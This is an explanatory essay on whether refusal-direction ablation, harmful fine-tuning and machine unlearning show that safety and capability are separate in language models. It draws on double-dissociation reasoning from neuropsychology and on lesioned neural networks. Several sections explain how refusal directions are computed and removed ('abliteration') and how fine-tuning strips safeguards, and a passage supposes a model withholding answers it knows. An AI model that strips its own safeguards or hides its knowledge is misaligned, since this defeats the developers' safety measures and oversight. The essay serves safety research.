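# Whether refusal ablation, harmful fine-tuning and unlearning show that safety and capability are separate in language models

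## What is the claim that safety and capability come apart in language models?

A large language model is a program that has learned to write by training on very large amounts of text. Its capabilities are what it can do, and its safety here means how it tends to respond when someone asks for something dangerous. Two results from 2024 suggest that these are separate inside the model, so that one can be removed while the other remains.

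Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, edited chat models to stop them refusing harmful requests, and the models scored about the same on knowledge tests as before. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained models until the models failed a test of hazardous knowledge, and reported little change in the models' general abilities.

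When one patient with brain damage loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, neuropsychologists take this as a sign that the two abilities depend on different parts of the mind. The same reasoning applied to language models would imply that safety and capability are separate.

### Where a model's knowledge and refusals come from

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides this training into stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples by predicting how each text continues. The resulting base model contains most of the finished model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and history, but it has no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

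Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. Developers fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to turn down. Its best-known result is refusal, as when a user asks for help making a bomb and the model apologises and declines.

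Post-training teaches a model to refuse requests by adjusting the same network that gained its knowledge in pre-training. Safety and capability may seem separate because the model learns to refuse after it gains that knowledge, but the order alone does not determine where in the network the refusal behavior ends up.

### What researchers take away

At each layer, the network represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which the central list is the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the network converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token.

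A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, so two groups of such lists can differ along a direction in that space. Arditi and colleagues recorded the residual stream while a model read harmful instructions, which it would normally refuse, and again while it read harmless ones. They averaged each set of recordings and subtracted one average from the other to get the refusal direction. Directional ablation removes the part of every activation that lies along this direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

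Harmful fine-tuning also makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. It does so through further training, which changes the weights without anyone having to know where the model represents refusal. It is an obvious risk for models whose weights anyone can download. Li and colleagues also list it as a threat to models that companies keep on their own servers, because some companies let customers fine-tune them through an online interface.

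Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result as a model that nobody can tell apart from one never trained on the unwanted material. Retraining from scratch without that material would achieve this, but developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers therefore train the existing model a little further, using a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous topic and a "retain set" of texts on subjects the model should still know, such as general biology.

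Li and colleagues' method is now usually called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It pushes the model's activations on the dangerous topic towards a random vector and keeps them close to their old values on other topics. Some versions of the paper use the name CUT, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) identifies as the same method. Researchers dispute whether such training deletes knowledge, and Łucki and colleagues argue that it mostly hides the knowledge.

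### How researchers measure what is left

Two multiple-choice tests recur in this work. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built to cover hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They left out the most sensitive material and asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing the test would not help an attacker. One version of their paper gives 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* gives 3,668 for the public dataset.

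The other test is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Questions on both tests have four answer choices, so guessing yields 25%. People without specialist training scored 34.5% on MMLU, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

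Refusals could distort such a test, since a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it correctly. Łucki and colleagues avoid this by counting whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of what it would write. This gives them an answer even from a model inclined to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues measure refusal in two ways. They search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they use a separate model to class the reply as safe or unsafe. The second measure matters because a reply can omit the apology and still contain nothing harmful.

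### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, one intervention impairs behaviour A but spares behaviour B. A double dissociation adds a second intervention that impairs B but spares A. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955.

Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, illustrates it with two patients. Surgeons had removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of HM's brain. HM could still repeat six digits, a standard test of short-term memory, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, whose left parietal lobe was damaged in a head injury, had the opposite problem. KF could recall only the first of two digits but had a normal ability to learn new material for the long term.

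According to the leading theory of the 1960s, everything entered long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case alone would not have changed many minds, because it fitted that theory well enough. His short-term memory worked, and something later had failed. But the theory ruled out a patient who had lost short-term memory and could still form long-term memories. KF was such a patient, and opinion moved towards a theory with another route into long-term memory.

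Neuropsychologists differ in how strongly they state the conclusion from such a pair. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the phrase "relative functional independence", which is a much weaker claim than complete separation.

### The argument

For language models, the interventions take the place of the brain injuries, and by analogy they count as lesions. The claim then looks like this:

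| Intervention | Refusal | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed (directional ablation or harmful fine-tuning) | Impaired | Spared |
| Knowledge unlearned (RMU and similar methods) | Spared | Impaired |

These entries must be true for the claim to hold, and experiments may or may not support them. The entry for refusal after unlearning needs particular care because Li and colleagues checked what their method preserved with MMLU and with MT-Bench, a test of conversational skill, and neither tests refusal.

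Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Directional ablation and harmful fine-tuning impair a model's refusal and spare its knowledge.
2. Unlearning impairs a model's knowledge of a chosen topic and spares its refusal.
3. If one intervention impairs A and spares B, and another impairs B and spares A, the best explanation is that A and B are separate.
4. Refusal is representative of a model's safety dispositions, and tested knowledge is representative of its capabilities.
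5. Therefore safety dispositions and capabilities are separate in language models.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines results from work done for other purposes. Arditi and colleagues set out to explain refusal, and Li and colleagues set out to make models less useful to attackers.

Premises 1 and 2 depend on experimental results. Premise 3 comes from neuropsychology, where, according to Davies, a double dissociation supports a theory but doesn't prove it. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but without it the conclusion covers only refusals and answers to multiple-choice questions.

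### Refusal and safety, knowledge and capability

Refusing is one behaviour, whereas a safety disposition is a broader tendency to act safely that can succeed or fail in many behaviours. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) study tendencies of this kind, which they call propensities, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxic language and choices that violate norms. A model could refuse every request for help building a weapon and still flatter its users into bad decisions.

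Their paper also has a formal way to tell a propensity from a capability. More capability never hurts: if a system has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. With a propensity, a system can have too much as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

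P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Refusal fits this shape because a model can help attackers if it refuses too little and stops being useful if it refuses too much.

Developers no longer equate safety with refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about pyrotechnics, one worded neutrally and one more openly suspect. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other.

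For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of training from the user's apparent intent to the content of the reply. The model learned to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that suggests alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives general guidance but leaves out operational detail. During reinforcement learning, each reply's reward was its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so a plainly unsafe reply received nothing, however helpful it was, and a bare refusal received little. A model trained this way can be safe while refusing less. If an intervention removed its refusals, that alone would not show whether the model had also stopped keeping unsafe content out of its other replies.

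Capability is also broader than knowledge, because it includes everything a model can do, and facts are only part of that. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own test, WMDP. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues give a simpler example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could complete a statement of the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2.

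Abilities that draw on the same facts can differ too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes producing harmful content from recognising and explaining it, and treats these as abilities that a model can lose separately. A multiple-choice test measures something closer to recognition, so a model's score may be a poor guide to what the model could write.

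### What "separate" can mean

The conclusion of the argument also turns on the word "separate", which has at least three meanings here.

Two features of a system are separately modifiable if you can change either one without changing the other. Saul Sternberg uses this criterion to divide mental processes into parts in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*. One experimental factor affects part A but not part B, and another affects B but not A. A double dissociation is evidence of separate modifiability.

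Two features of a system have separate mechanisms if different components produce them. This is a claim about how the system is built, so changing one feature and watching the other is not enough to establish it.

Two features vary freely if each can take any value regardless of the other's value. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, describe something similar when they call cooperativeness and competitiveness separate constructs, meaning that an agent can be high on both, on one or on neither. If safety and capability varied freely in language models, a model of any ability could have any level of safety. Romero and colleagues expect many different profiles of capabilities and propensities, but that doesn't imply that every profile is possible.

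A shower with two taps shows why the difference matters. Suppose the hot tap supplies water at 60°C and the cold tap at 10°C, each at up to 10 litres a minute. With both taps half open, the shower runs at 10 litres a minute and 35°C. Opening both further by the same amount increases the flow but keeps the temperature at 35°C. Turning the hot tap up by one litre a minute and the cold tap down by the same amount raises the temperature to 40°C without changing the flow.

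So flow and temperature are separately modifiable, but they do not have separate mechanisms, because the same two taps produce both. They also do not vary freely. At the full 20 litres a minute the water can only be 35°C, and at 60°C it can flow at most 10 litres a minute.

Refusal may depend on capability in a comparable way. As *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) notes, a model must identify the harmful meaning of a request before it can refuse on that ground, and identifying meaning is a capability. An intervention might still remove refusal and leave the understanding intact, in which case refusal could be modified on its own. But a model too weak to tell harmful requests from harmless ones could not refuse selectively, whatever its safety training. This would be true even if refusal had a separate mechanism, because that mechanism would still rely on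 the model's ability to recognise harm.

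## What can a double dissociation show about how a system is built?

Premise 3 is an inference from the pattern of abilities a system loses to how the system is built. Neuropsychologists have relied on this inference in studying patients since the 1950s. Since the late 1970s, neural network researchers have tested it by damaging networks whose structure they know, to see whether opposite deficits can appear in networks without separate parts. These networks are much smaller than language models, but they also learn by adjusting weights, so the experiments are at least as relevant to language models as the studies of patients are.

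### Why one deficit is not enough

Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage leaves discrimination by touch intact, that doesn't establish that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch. Teuber warned, in a passage that Davies quotes, that sight might just be more vulnerable than touch to damage there.

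He was thinking of experiments on rats. Karl Lashley had reported in 1930 that rats did badly in a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, whichever part it was. In a simpler maze, losing as much as 50% had no effect. This difference doesn't show that a rat has one organ for complex mazes and another for simple ones.

Tim Shallice, a neuropsychologist whose 1988 book shaped the later debate, called such cases resource artefacts. His example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a damaged reading system fails on them first. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a bad knee, who may walk normally but be unable to run, although both use the knee.

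Refusal may be easier to disrupt than the abilities that capability tests measure. A chat model learns to refuse from far fewer examples than it learns its general knowledge from. A multiple-choice test can also miss mild damage, because the model only has to rank the right letter above three others. An intervention that removes refusal but leaves test scores unchanged may therefore have mildly damaged everything, with the damage visible only in refusal.

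### Why the scores have to cross

A second patient with the opposite deficit is the usual remedy, but it matters how one compares the two patients. These invented scores, in percent correct, show why:

| Patient | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 40 |
| D | 30 | 85 |

Damage to a single resource can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose the score on Task II equals the percentage of the resource left, while the score on Task I stays at 90 until half the resource has gone and then drops to 20. Patient A, with 60% left, scores 90 on Task I and 60 on Task II. Patient B, with 40% left, scores 20 on Task I and 40 on Task II. A does better on Task I than on Task II and B does the reverse, but A beats B on both tasks.

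The amount of one shared resource that each patient has left cannot explain the scores of C and D. If having more of the resource never lowers a score on either task, C must have more than D to beat D on Task I, but D must have more than C to beat C on Task II. Both cannot be true, so C and D must differ in something else.

The comparison that matters is therefore between patients on the same task, a point Davies credits to Shallice. This suits language models because their scores on different measures have no common scale. Two refusal rates from the same set of requests are easy to compare, but a 60% refusal rate is not equivalent to a 60% test score.

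Teuber also wanted each patient's better score to be normal. Davies points out that a single resource can be ruled out without this condition, but it is still useful. If C also scored 90 on Task I before the injury, C can do Task I just as well without whatever the injury destroyed. If C used to score 100, the lost part may have served both tasks.

### What a crossed pair leaves open

Crossed scores rule out one rival explanation, but Davies describes several others that they leave open. The two tasks may share most of their components and differ in one or two, or they may share all of them. Suppose a system has two components, M1 and M2, and both tasks use both, but Task I depends more on M1 and Task II depends more on M2. Partial damage to M1 then ruins performance on Task I but largely spares Task II, and partial damage to M2 does the reverse.

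Shallice himself gave an example of a double dissociation in a system without separate components. Two patients each have a blind patch, one at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and the other at 15 degrees. Each can see where the other is blind, so the double dissociation is perfect. Yet the cells that handle these two positions belong to one continuous map, and it would be odd to call them separate systems.

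In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater argues that a double dissociation can be extreme even when two tasks depend on almost entirely the same system, so the size of the effect doesn't show how much they share. One of the paper's examples from outside the brain is food allergy. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew nothing of anatomy might infer that each food has its own digestive system, but the same system digests both, apart from some small chemical differences.

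In another of Chater's examples, two tasks normally use the same parts of the body in the same way, without even small differences. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both use the legs and the right hand. A right-handed person who injures that hand can't write, but can still pick fruit with the left. One who injures their legs can't pick fruit, but can still write sitting down. The injuries affect the tasks differently only because each task allows a different substitute. Multiple-choice tests also allow substitutes, since a model can sometimes find the right letter by ruling out the others. An unchanged score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model reached its answers in the same way as before.

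### A network that reads words

Connectionists, who model the mind with artificial neural networks, tested whether what these arguments say could happen actually does. Their best-known case is deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage and leads people to make errors such as reading "river" as "ocean". One patient, PW, could read 67% of concrete words (such as the names of objects) but only 13% of abstract ones. Another, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. The obvious inference is that the mind has separate machinery for each kind of word.

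Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, trained a network that had no such division. It learned 40 four-letter words, half of them concrete and half abstract, many in look-alike pairs such as "tart" and "tact". Signals ran from units for letters, through 10 intermediate units, to units for features of meaning, and from there to units for speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a roughly right pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. Every word used the whole network. The relevant built-in difference between the two kinds of word was that concrete words had more features of meaning.

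They then removed connections at random. They damaged five places in the network at nine levels of severity, with 50 separate lesions for each combination, and counted the words that the network still pronounced correctly. Some of the averages were:

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
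| Intermediate units to meaning | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up units to meaning | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

In the first and fourth rows, the network with damage near the letters read more concrete words correctly than the other network but fewer abstract ones, so no single resource of the kind described above explains both rows. However, both lesions impaired both kinds of word. The undamaged network read all 40 words correctly, while after either lesion it failed on at least a fifth of the concrete words and at least a fifth of the abstract ones. The advantage for abstract words also appeared only after severe damage to the clean-up connections.

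Plaut and Shallice explain the result by how much each kind of word depends on each pathway. Concrete words have many features, so they activate the clean-up units strongly and benefit a lot from them. Abstract words benefit less and rely more on the direct route from letters to meaning. The activity of the clean-up units supports this explanation, since it settled near 0 or 1 for concrete words and stayed near 0.5 for abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice had also expected abstract words to be closer to their final meanings before clean-up began, but found that concrete words were closer.

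The network therefore behaves like Davies's system with M1 and M2. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) concluded that the network's specialisation for the two kinds of word did not correspond transparently to its structure. He looked at individual lesions as well as averages. As Malharin and colleagues report, damage near the letters mostly hurt abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mostly hurt concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. These individual results weaken the inference more than the averages do, because a neuropsychologist often has one patient with each deficit, and both could have suffered the same amount of damage in the same place.

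Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network with only letter units, meaning units and two sets of connections. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and treated the 100 copies as patients. When they removed connections between the letter and meaning units, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they removed connections among the meaning units, nearly every patient did worse on concrete words. The results therefore matched Plaut's for only one of his two pathways.

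They set a low standard of proof, counting a double dissociation if some patients did worse on one kind of word and some on the other. This is the same within-patient comparison that fails for A and B in the table of invented scores. Any set of 100 results that fell on both sides of the line of equal performance would pass. Juola and Plunkett give this explanation in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argue that these were just the two tails of a bell curve, where taking an extreme case from each end gives two patients with opposite deficits.

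### Whether the effect survives in larger networks

Shallice had anticipated this kind of objection. In 1978 Charles Wood had trained a very small network to remember two patterns that differed at just two units. Removing one of those units damaged one memory, and removing the other damaged the second. Shallice replied that a brain has millions of neurons and that no single one matters much. *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?* (Ganis and Chater, 1991) quotes his two conditions for a convincing counterexample. Each neuron must have little influence on the output before the damage, and the damaged neurons must not be chosen by a procedure designed to produce the dissociation.

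*Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) shows how much the first condition matters. It describes a network with 16 hidden units, the units between input and output, trained on 256 patterns, of which 224 followed one rule and 32 followed another. Removing one connection caused errors on 0.4% of the majority patterns and 50% of the minority ones. Removing another caused errors on 41.5% of the majority patterns and none of the minority ones. These results form a strong double dissociation, even though neither connection had an identifiable function. The network had only twice as many hidden units as the task required, so its output depended heavily on a few connections.

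*Connectionist Neuropsychology* reviews later work by Bullinaria and Chater in which apparent double dissociations became single ones as networks grew and processing spread over more units. It also gives a test for whether a network is large enough. The test divides each connection's contribution to a unit by the total input that the unit receives. If the ratio is well below 1 for almost all connections, losing one connection changes little. In the paper's example, many ratios exceeded 1 with 30 hidden units, but very few did with 100. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

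In the single dissociations that remained, the network lost exceptions before it lost patterns that fit a general rule. Those patterns reinforce one another during training, so the network learns them early and ends with a wide margin for error on them. It learns exceptions later and with a narrow margin, so they fail first when damage reduces the margins.

Bullinaria reports an exception in which general damage to a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation. Frequent practice also widens the margin, so frequency and regularity have opposing effects when a network is trained often on irregular patterns and rarely on regular ones. This could apply to a language model, which is trained on refusals and facts about chemistry at very different rates and at different stages.

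Bullinaria does not dispute Plaut's result. The two damaged pathways contribute to the two kinds of word in different degrees, so one should expect opposite deficits. He thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call the pathways modules, and he suggests that everyone stop using the word. This seems right. A double dissociation in a large network is some evidence that two behaviours depend unequally on different parts of it, but not that each behaviour has a part to itself.

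The reply may not fully protect the inference when the network is a language model. These models have billions of weights, so they are large enough. But Bullinaria and Chater's results concern damage spread at random or over the whole network, and neither directional ablation nor unlearning does that kind of damage. Ablation changes every layer, but only in one chosen respect. A large network can withstand damage to single connections and still respond sharply to a change that affects all of them together.

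### One variable that moves two ways

Ganis and Chater built a network with exactly this property. It draws by repeating a single equation,

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1)),

and plotting each value against the one before. If λ, which sets the strength of feedback, is below 2, the points form a spiral. If it is above 2, they form a loop. The network draws spirals with λ at 1.95 and loops with λ at 2.05. Ganis and Chater spread each part of the calculation over a group of units, so that no unit mattered more than another.

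Excitatory connections raise the feedback and inhibitory ones lower it. Damage that destroys more excitatory than inhibitory connections might multiply λ by 0.95. The setting for loops then falls to about 1.95, so the network draws a spiral instead, though it can still draw spirals. Damage that destroys more inhibitory connections might multiply λ by 1.05, and then the network can draw only loops. Each lesion abolishes one skill and spares the other, even though both skills depend on the same mechanism and the same number.

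A single variable explains the scores even though they cross. The earlier proof assumed that more of the resource never lowers a score, but here more feedback helps loops and harms spirals.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce a double dissociation as well as a single dissociation. Their alternative belongs to what is now called state-trace analysis, which plots each condition of an experiment as a point, with the score on one task on the horizontal axis and the score on the other on the vertical axis. If one variable drives both scores, and each score only rises or only falls as that variable increases, all the points lie on a curve that only rises or only falls. Evidence against a single variable comes from what Dunn and Kirsner call a reversed association, in which the two scores move together between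 some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij describe this as a stronger version of double dissociation that is enough to infer at least two processes.

A reversed association needs at least three conditions, and a language model supplies the third for free, because researchers can test the original model too. Take these invented scores:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Hazardous-knowledge test |
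|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% |
| Refusal removed | 5% | 60% |
| Knowledge unlearned | 95% | 30% |

This would be a perfect double dissociation, but a single variable could explain it: how much the model withholds. When the model withholds little, it refuses almost nothing and answers the test. When it withholds more, it refuses harmful requests but still answers the test. When it withholds the most, it refuses harmful requests and also withholds its answers on the test. The three rows therefore don't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

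Suppose that removing refusal had also lowered the test score by three points, to 57%, and that unlearning had lowered the refusal rate by five points, to 90%. The original model would then score higher than both altered models on both measures, and each altered model would score higher than the other on one measure. No curve that only rises or only falls passes through all three points, so at least two things must have changed. But the second might be general damage of the sort that any editing causes. The conclusion that two things changed would then depend on a few points of such damage, which show nothing about safety or knowledge. Even a clear reversed association is evidence only about the number of variables that changed, which need not be the number of mechanisms in the system.

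### What kind of evidence it is

Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz denied this as early as 1968, and Davies doubts that neuropsychologists ever relied on a special rule for inferring modules from double dissociations. On his account, they use inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do. A double dissociation is evidence for separate components if they explain it better than the available alternatives do, and it becomes weaker evidence as good alternatives are found. Plaut's network and the loop-drawing network provide new alternatives, so double dissociations still support separate components, but less strongly.

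The value of a double dissociation depends on which theories are in competition. KF's case mattered because the leading theory of memory had ruled it out. The corresponding theory of language models would be that a model cannot lose either safety or capability without losing the other. A double dissociation would be strong evidence against this theory, but it would do little to show whether a model has separate mechanisms for the two or one mechanism that does both jobs with different emphasis.

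Davies also sets out what neuropsychologists assume when they use patients in this way, including that an injury can impair or delete a component but does not add a new one. Plaut, in *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, likewise describes the inference as assuming that components are discrete and that an injury can damage one and leave the rest intact. Directional ablation comes close to only removing something. Harmful fine-tuning and unlearning don't, because they are forms of training, and training can add something new. A model that fails a knowledge test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may have learned to do something else when the topic comes up.

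### Six conditions for a language model

A double dissociation in a language model is reasonable evidence of separate mechanisms if six conditions hold. Conditions 2, 3, 5 and 6 adapt requirements from the literature on patients and networks. Conditions 1 and 4 are new here and address features peculiar to trained models.

1. Both interventions start from the same model. Neuropsychologists can't arrange this, so they assume that all healthy minds have the same architecture. Researchers who work on language models have no need of the assumption, since they can copy one set of weights and alter each copy differently, as Malharin and colleagues did with their networks. If the refusal result comes from one company's model and the unlearning result from another's, the difference between the models may explain the pattern.

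2. Researchers test both behaviours after both interventions, with the same tests. This is part of Teuber's definition, but it is easy to miss when the two halves come from different papers. If unlearning lowers a model's score on hazardous biology, then the model without refusals has to sit that same test. A steady score on general knowledge would not do, because that isn't what the unlearned model lost.

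3. The scores cross, and each spared behaviour stays near its starting level. The crossing comes from Shallice and rules out a single resource that both behaviours need. The starting level comes from Teuber. "Near" should mean within the variation that repeated tests of the unaltered model would show. Plaut and Shallice's network meets the first half of this condition and fails the second.

4. The intervention removes the thing itself and not just its expression. A patient who has lost the power of speech may fail a spoken memory test with a perfect memory. In the same way, a model may hold knowledge that it no longer puts into its answers, or register that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Behaviour on one test cannot settle this. It takes other ways of asking, measurements of the model's internal activations, or attempts to bring the lost behaviour back with too little training to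 have taught it afresh.

5. No account with a single process fits the results as well. This is Dunn and Kirsner's objection turned into a requirement, with Davies's standard of the best explanation behind it. The withholding dial is one such account, and it makes a prediction that researchers can check by applying both interventions to one model. If a single dial is at work, removing refusal from an unlearned model should turn the dial back down and restore at least some of the knowledge. If the knowledge has really gone, removing refusal should make no difference to it.

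6. Nobody selected the interventions for producing the pattern. Shallice asked this of anyone who damages a network to refute the inference, and Juola and Plunkett's bell curve shows why it applies equally to anyone who wants to support it. With billions of weights to adjust, a long enough search could probably find a change that harms almost any behaviour and spares almost any other. Unlearning methods such as RMU involve a search of this kind by design, since they also train the model to stay the same on other topics. That some abilities survive is then partly an achievement of the training. It still shows that the knowledge and those abilities are separately modifiable, but it's weaker evidence that the model kept them apart before anyone intervened.

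## What does a model keep when its refusal direction is removed?

Premise 1 of the argument requires directional ablation to impair refusal and spare knowledge. Researchers have mostly used standard ability tests to check whether knowledge is spared, and the scores usually change very little. A few studies of other kinds of behaviour have found larger changes.

### How ablation works

The refusal direction is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones, scaled to length 1. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and these averages were (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

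Ablation replaces every activation x with

x' = x − r(r·x)

where the dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. If x = (2, 1), then r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part of x along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of r and x' is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along r.

Ablation makes activations that differ only along r identical. The point (2.6, 1.8) lies one unit further along r than (2, 1), and ablation sends both to (0.8, −0.6), so later layers receive the same input in either case. The model therefore loses whatever it used that difference for, which may be only refusal or may include other things.

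Ablation applies to every text the model processes, so it also changes how the model handles harmless requests. In the example, the harmless average (1, 1) extends 1.4 units along r, and ablation moves it to (0.16, −0.12). A real model loses a much smaller share of its activations, because ablation removes only one of its thousands of dimensions.

Arditi and colleagues compute candidate directions at many points in the network. They select one that stops refusals when removed, causes refusals when added, and otherwise changes the model's behaviour as little as possible. The last criterion favours the pattern that premise 1 describes, which slightly weakens the evidence under the sixth condition above. But the search only compares a limited list of candidates, so it is much less able to produce the pattern than a training method such as RMU.

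Changing the model's weights so that no layer can write along r makes the same edit permanent. Users of downloadable models call this "abliteration", and many models edited this way circulate online.

### The first result

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the refusal direction removed, they refused far less often and gave unsafe replies. When the researchers instead added the direction while the models read 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

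In the reverse test, adding the direction makes a model turn down even a harmless question about yoga. That should not happen if removing the direction stops refusals only by breaking something they depend on. The direction therefore helps produce refusals, although it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

To see what else had changed, Arditi and colleagues gave the edited models several ability tests. These are the results for Llama-3 70B, in percent:

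| Test | Original | Direction removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.9 | 79.8 | −0.1 |
| ARC (school science) | 71.8 | 71.5 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 91.2 | 90.8 | −0.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 61.8 | 59.5 | −2.3 |

The first three changes are small enough to be noise. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores on these three tests changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points, and chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent drop.

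Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA covers topics close to those that models refuse, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards lowered its TruthfulQA score. If they are right, the fall in score after ablation need not mean that the models lost knowledge. But the direction would then also affect how a model answers questions about conspiracies, so removing it would change more than refusals. Truthfulness could itself count as a safety disposition, in which case the fall is compatible with premise 1 but not with the idea that ablation affects refusal alone.

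### Ability scores in newer models

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) repeated the MMLU comparison on six newer models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Five scores moved by less than one point, and the sixth, for Qwen3-32B, fell by 2.1 points. They sampled 1,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even that fall could be noise.

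Some researchers think that refusal occupies several directions, and remove more than one. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B kept its MMLU score after several such ablations, while Qwen3-14B scored lower, which its authors cannot explain. Nguyen and colleagues had found a gain of 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B. The two studies removed different numbers of directions and ran the test differently. Nguyen and colleagues' models had to answer with a letter almost immediately, whereas the other study let its models reason in full first. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

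*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing 42 edited versions of ten models on general knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions and two sets of programming problems. Each version's score changed by an average of −4.2 to +0.9 points over the five tests. Differences of one or two points on a single test are small enough to be noise. But one version of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on one of the programming tests, and one version of Gemma-4-31B lost 8.4.

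These figures are only a rough guide to how much directional ablation reduces a model's abilities. Ten of the 42 versions, including the one that lost 13.2 points, came from a method that adjusts the weights without removing a particular direction. Some of the others still refused many requests, so their abilities may have survived partly because the edit did little. In some models, a feature of the architecture also lets part of the direction back in after it is removed. Young ran a control that corrected one directional method for this. With this more thorough removal, Gemma-4-31B lost an average of 21.4 points, and 53 points on one programming test, while OLMo-2-32B lost an average of 8.1.

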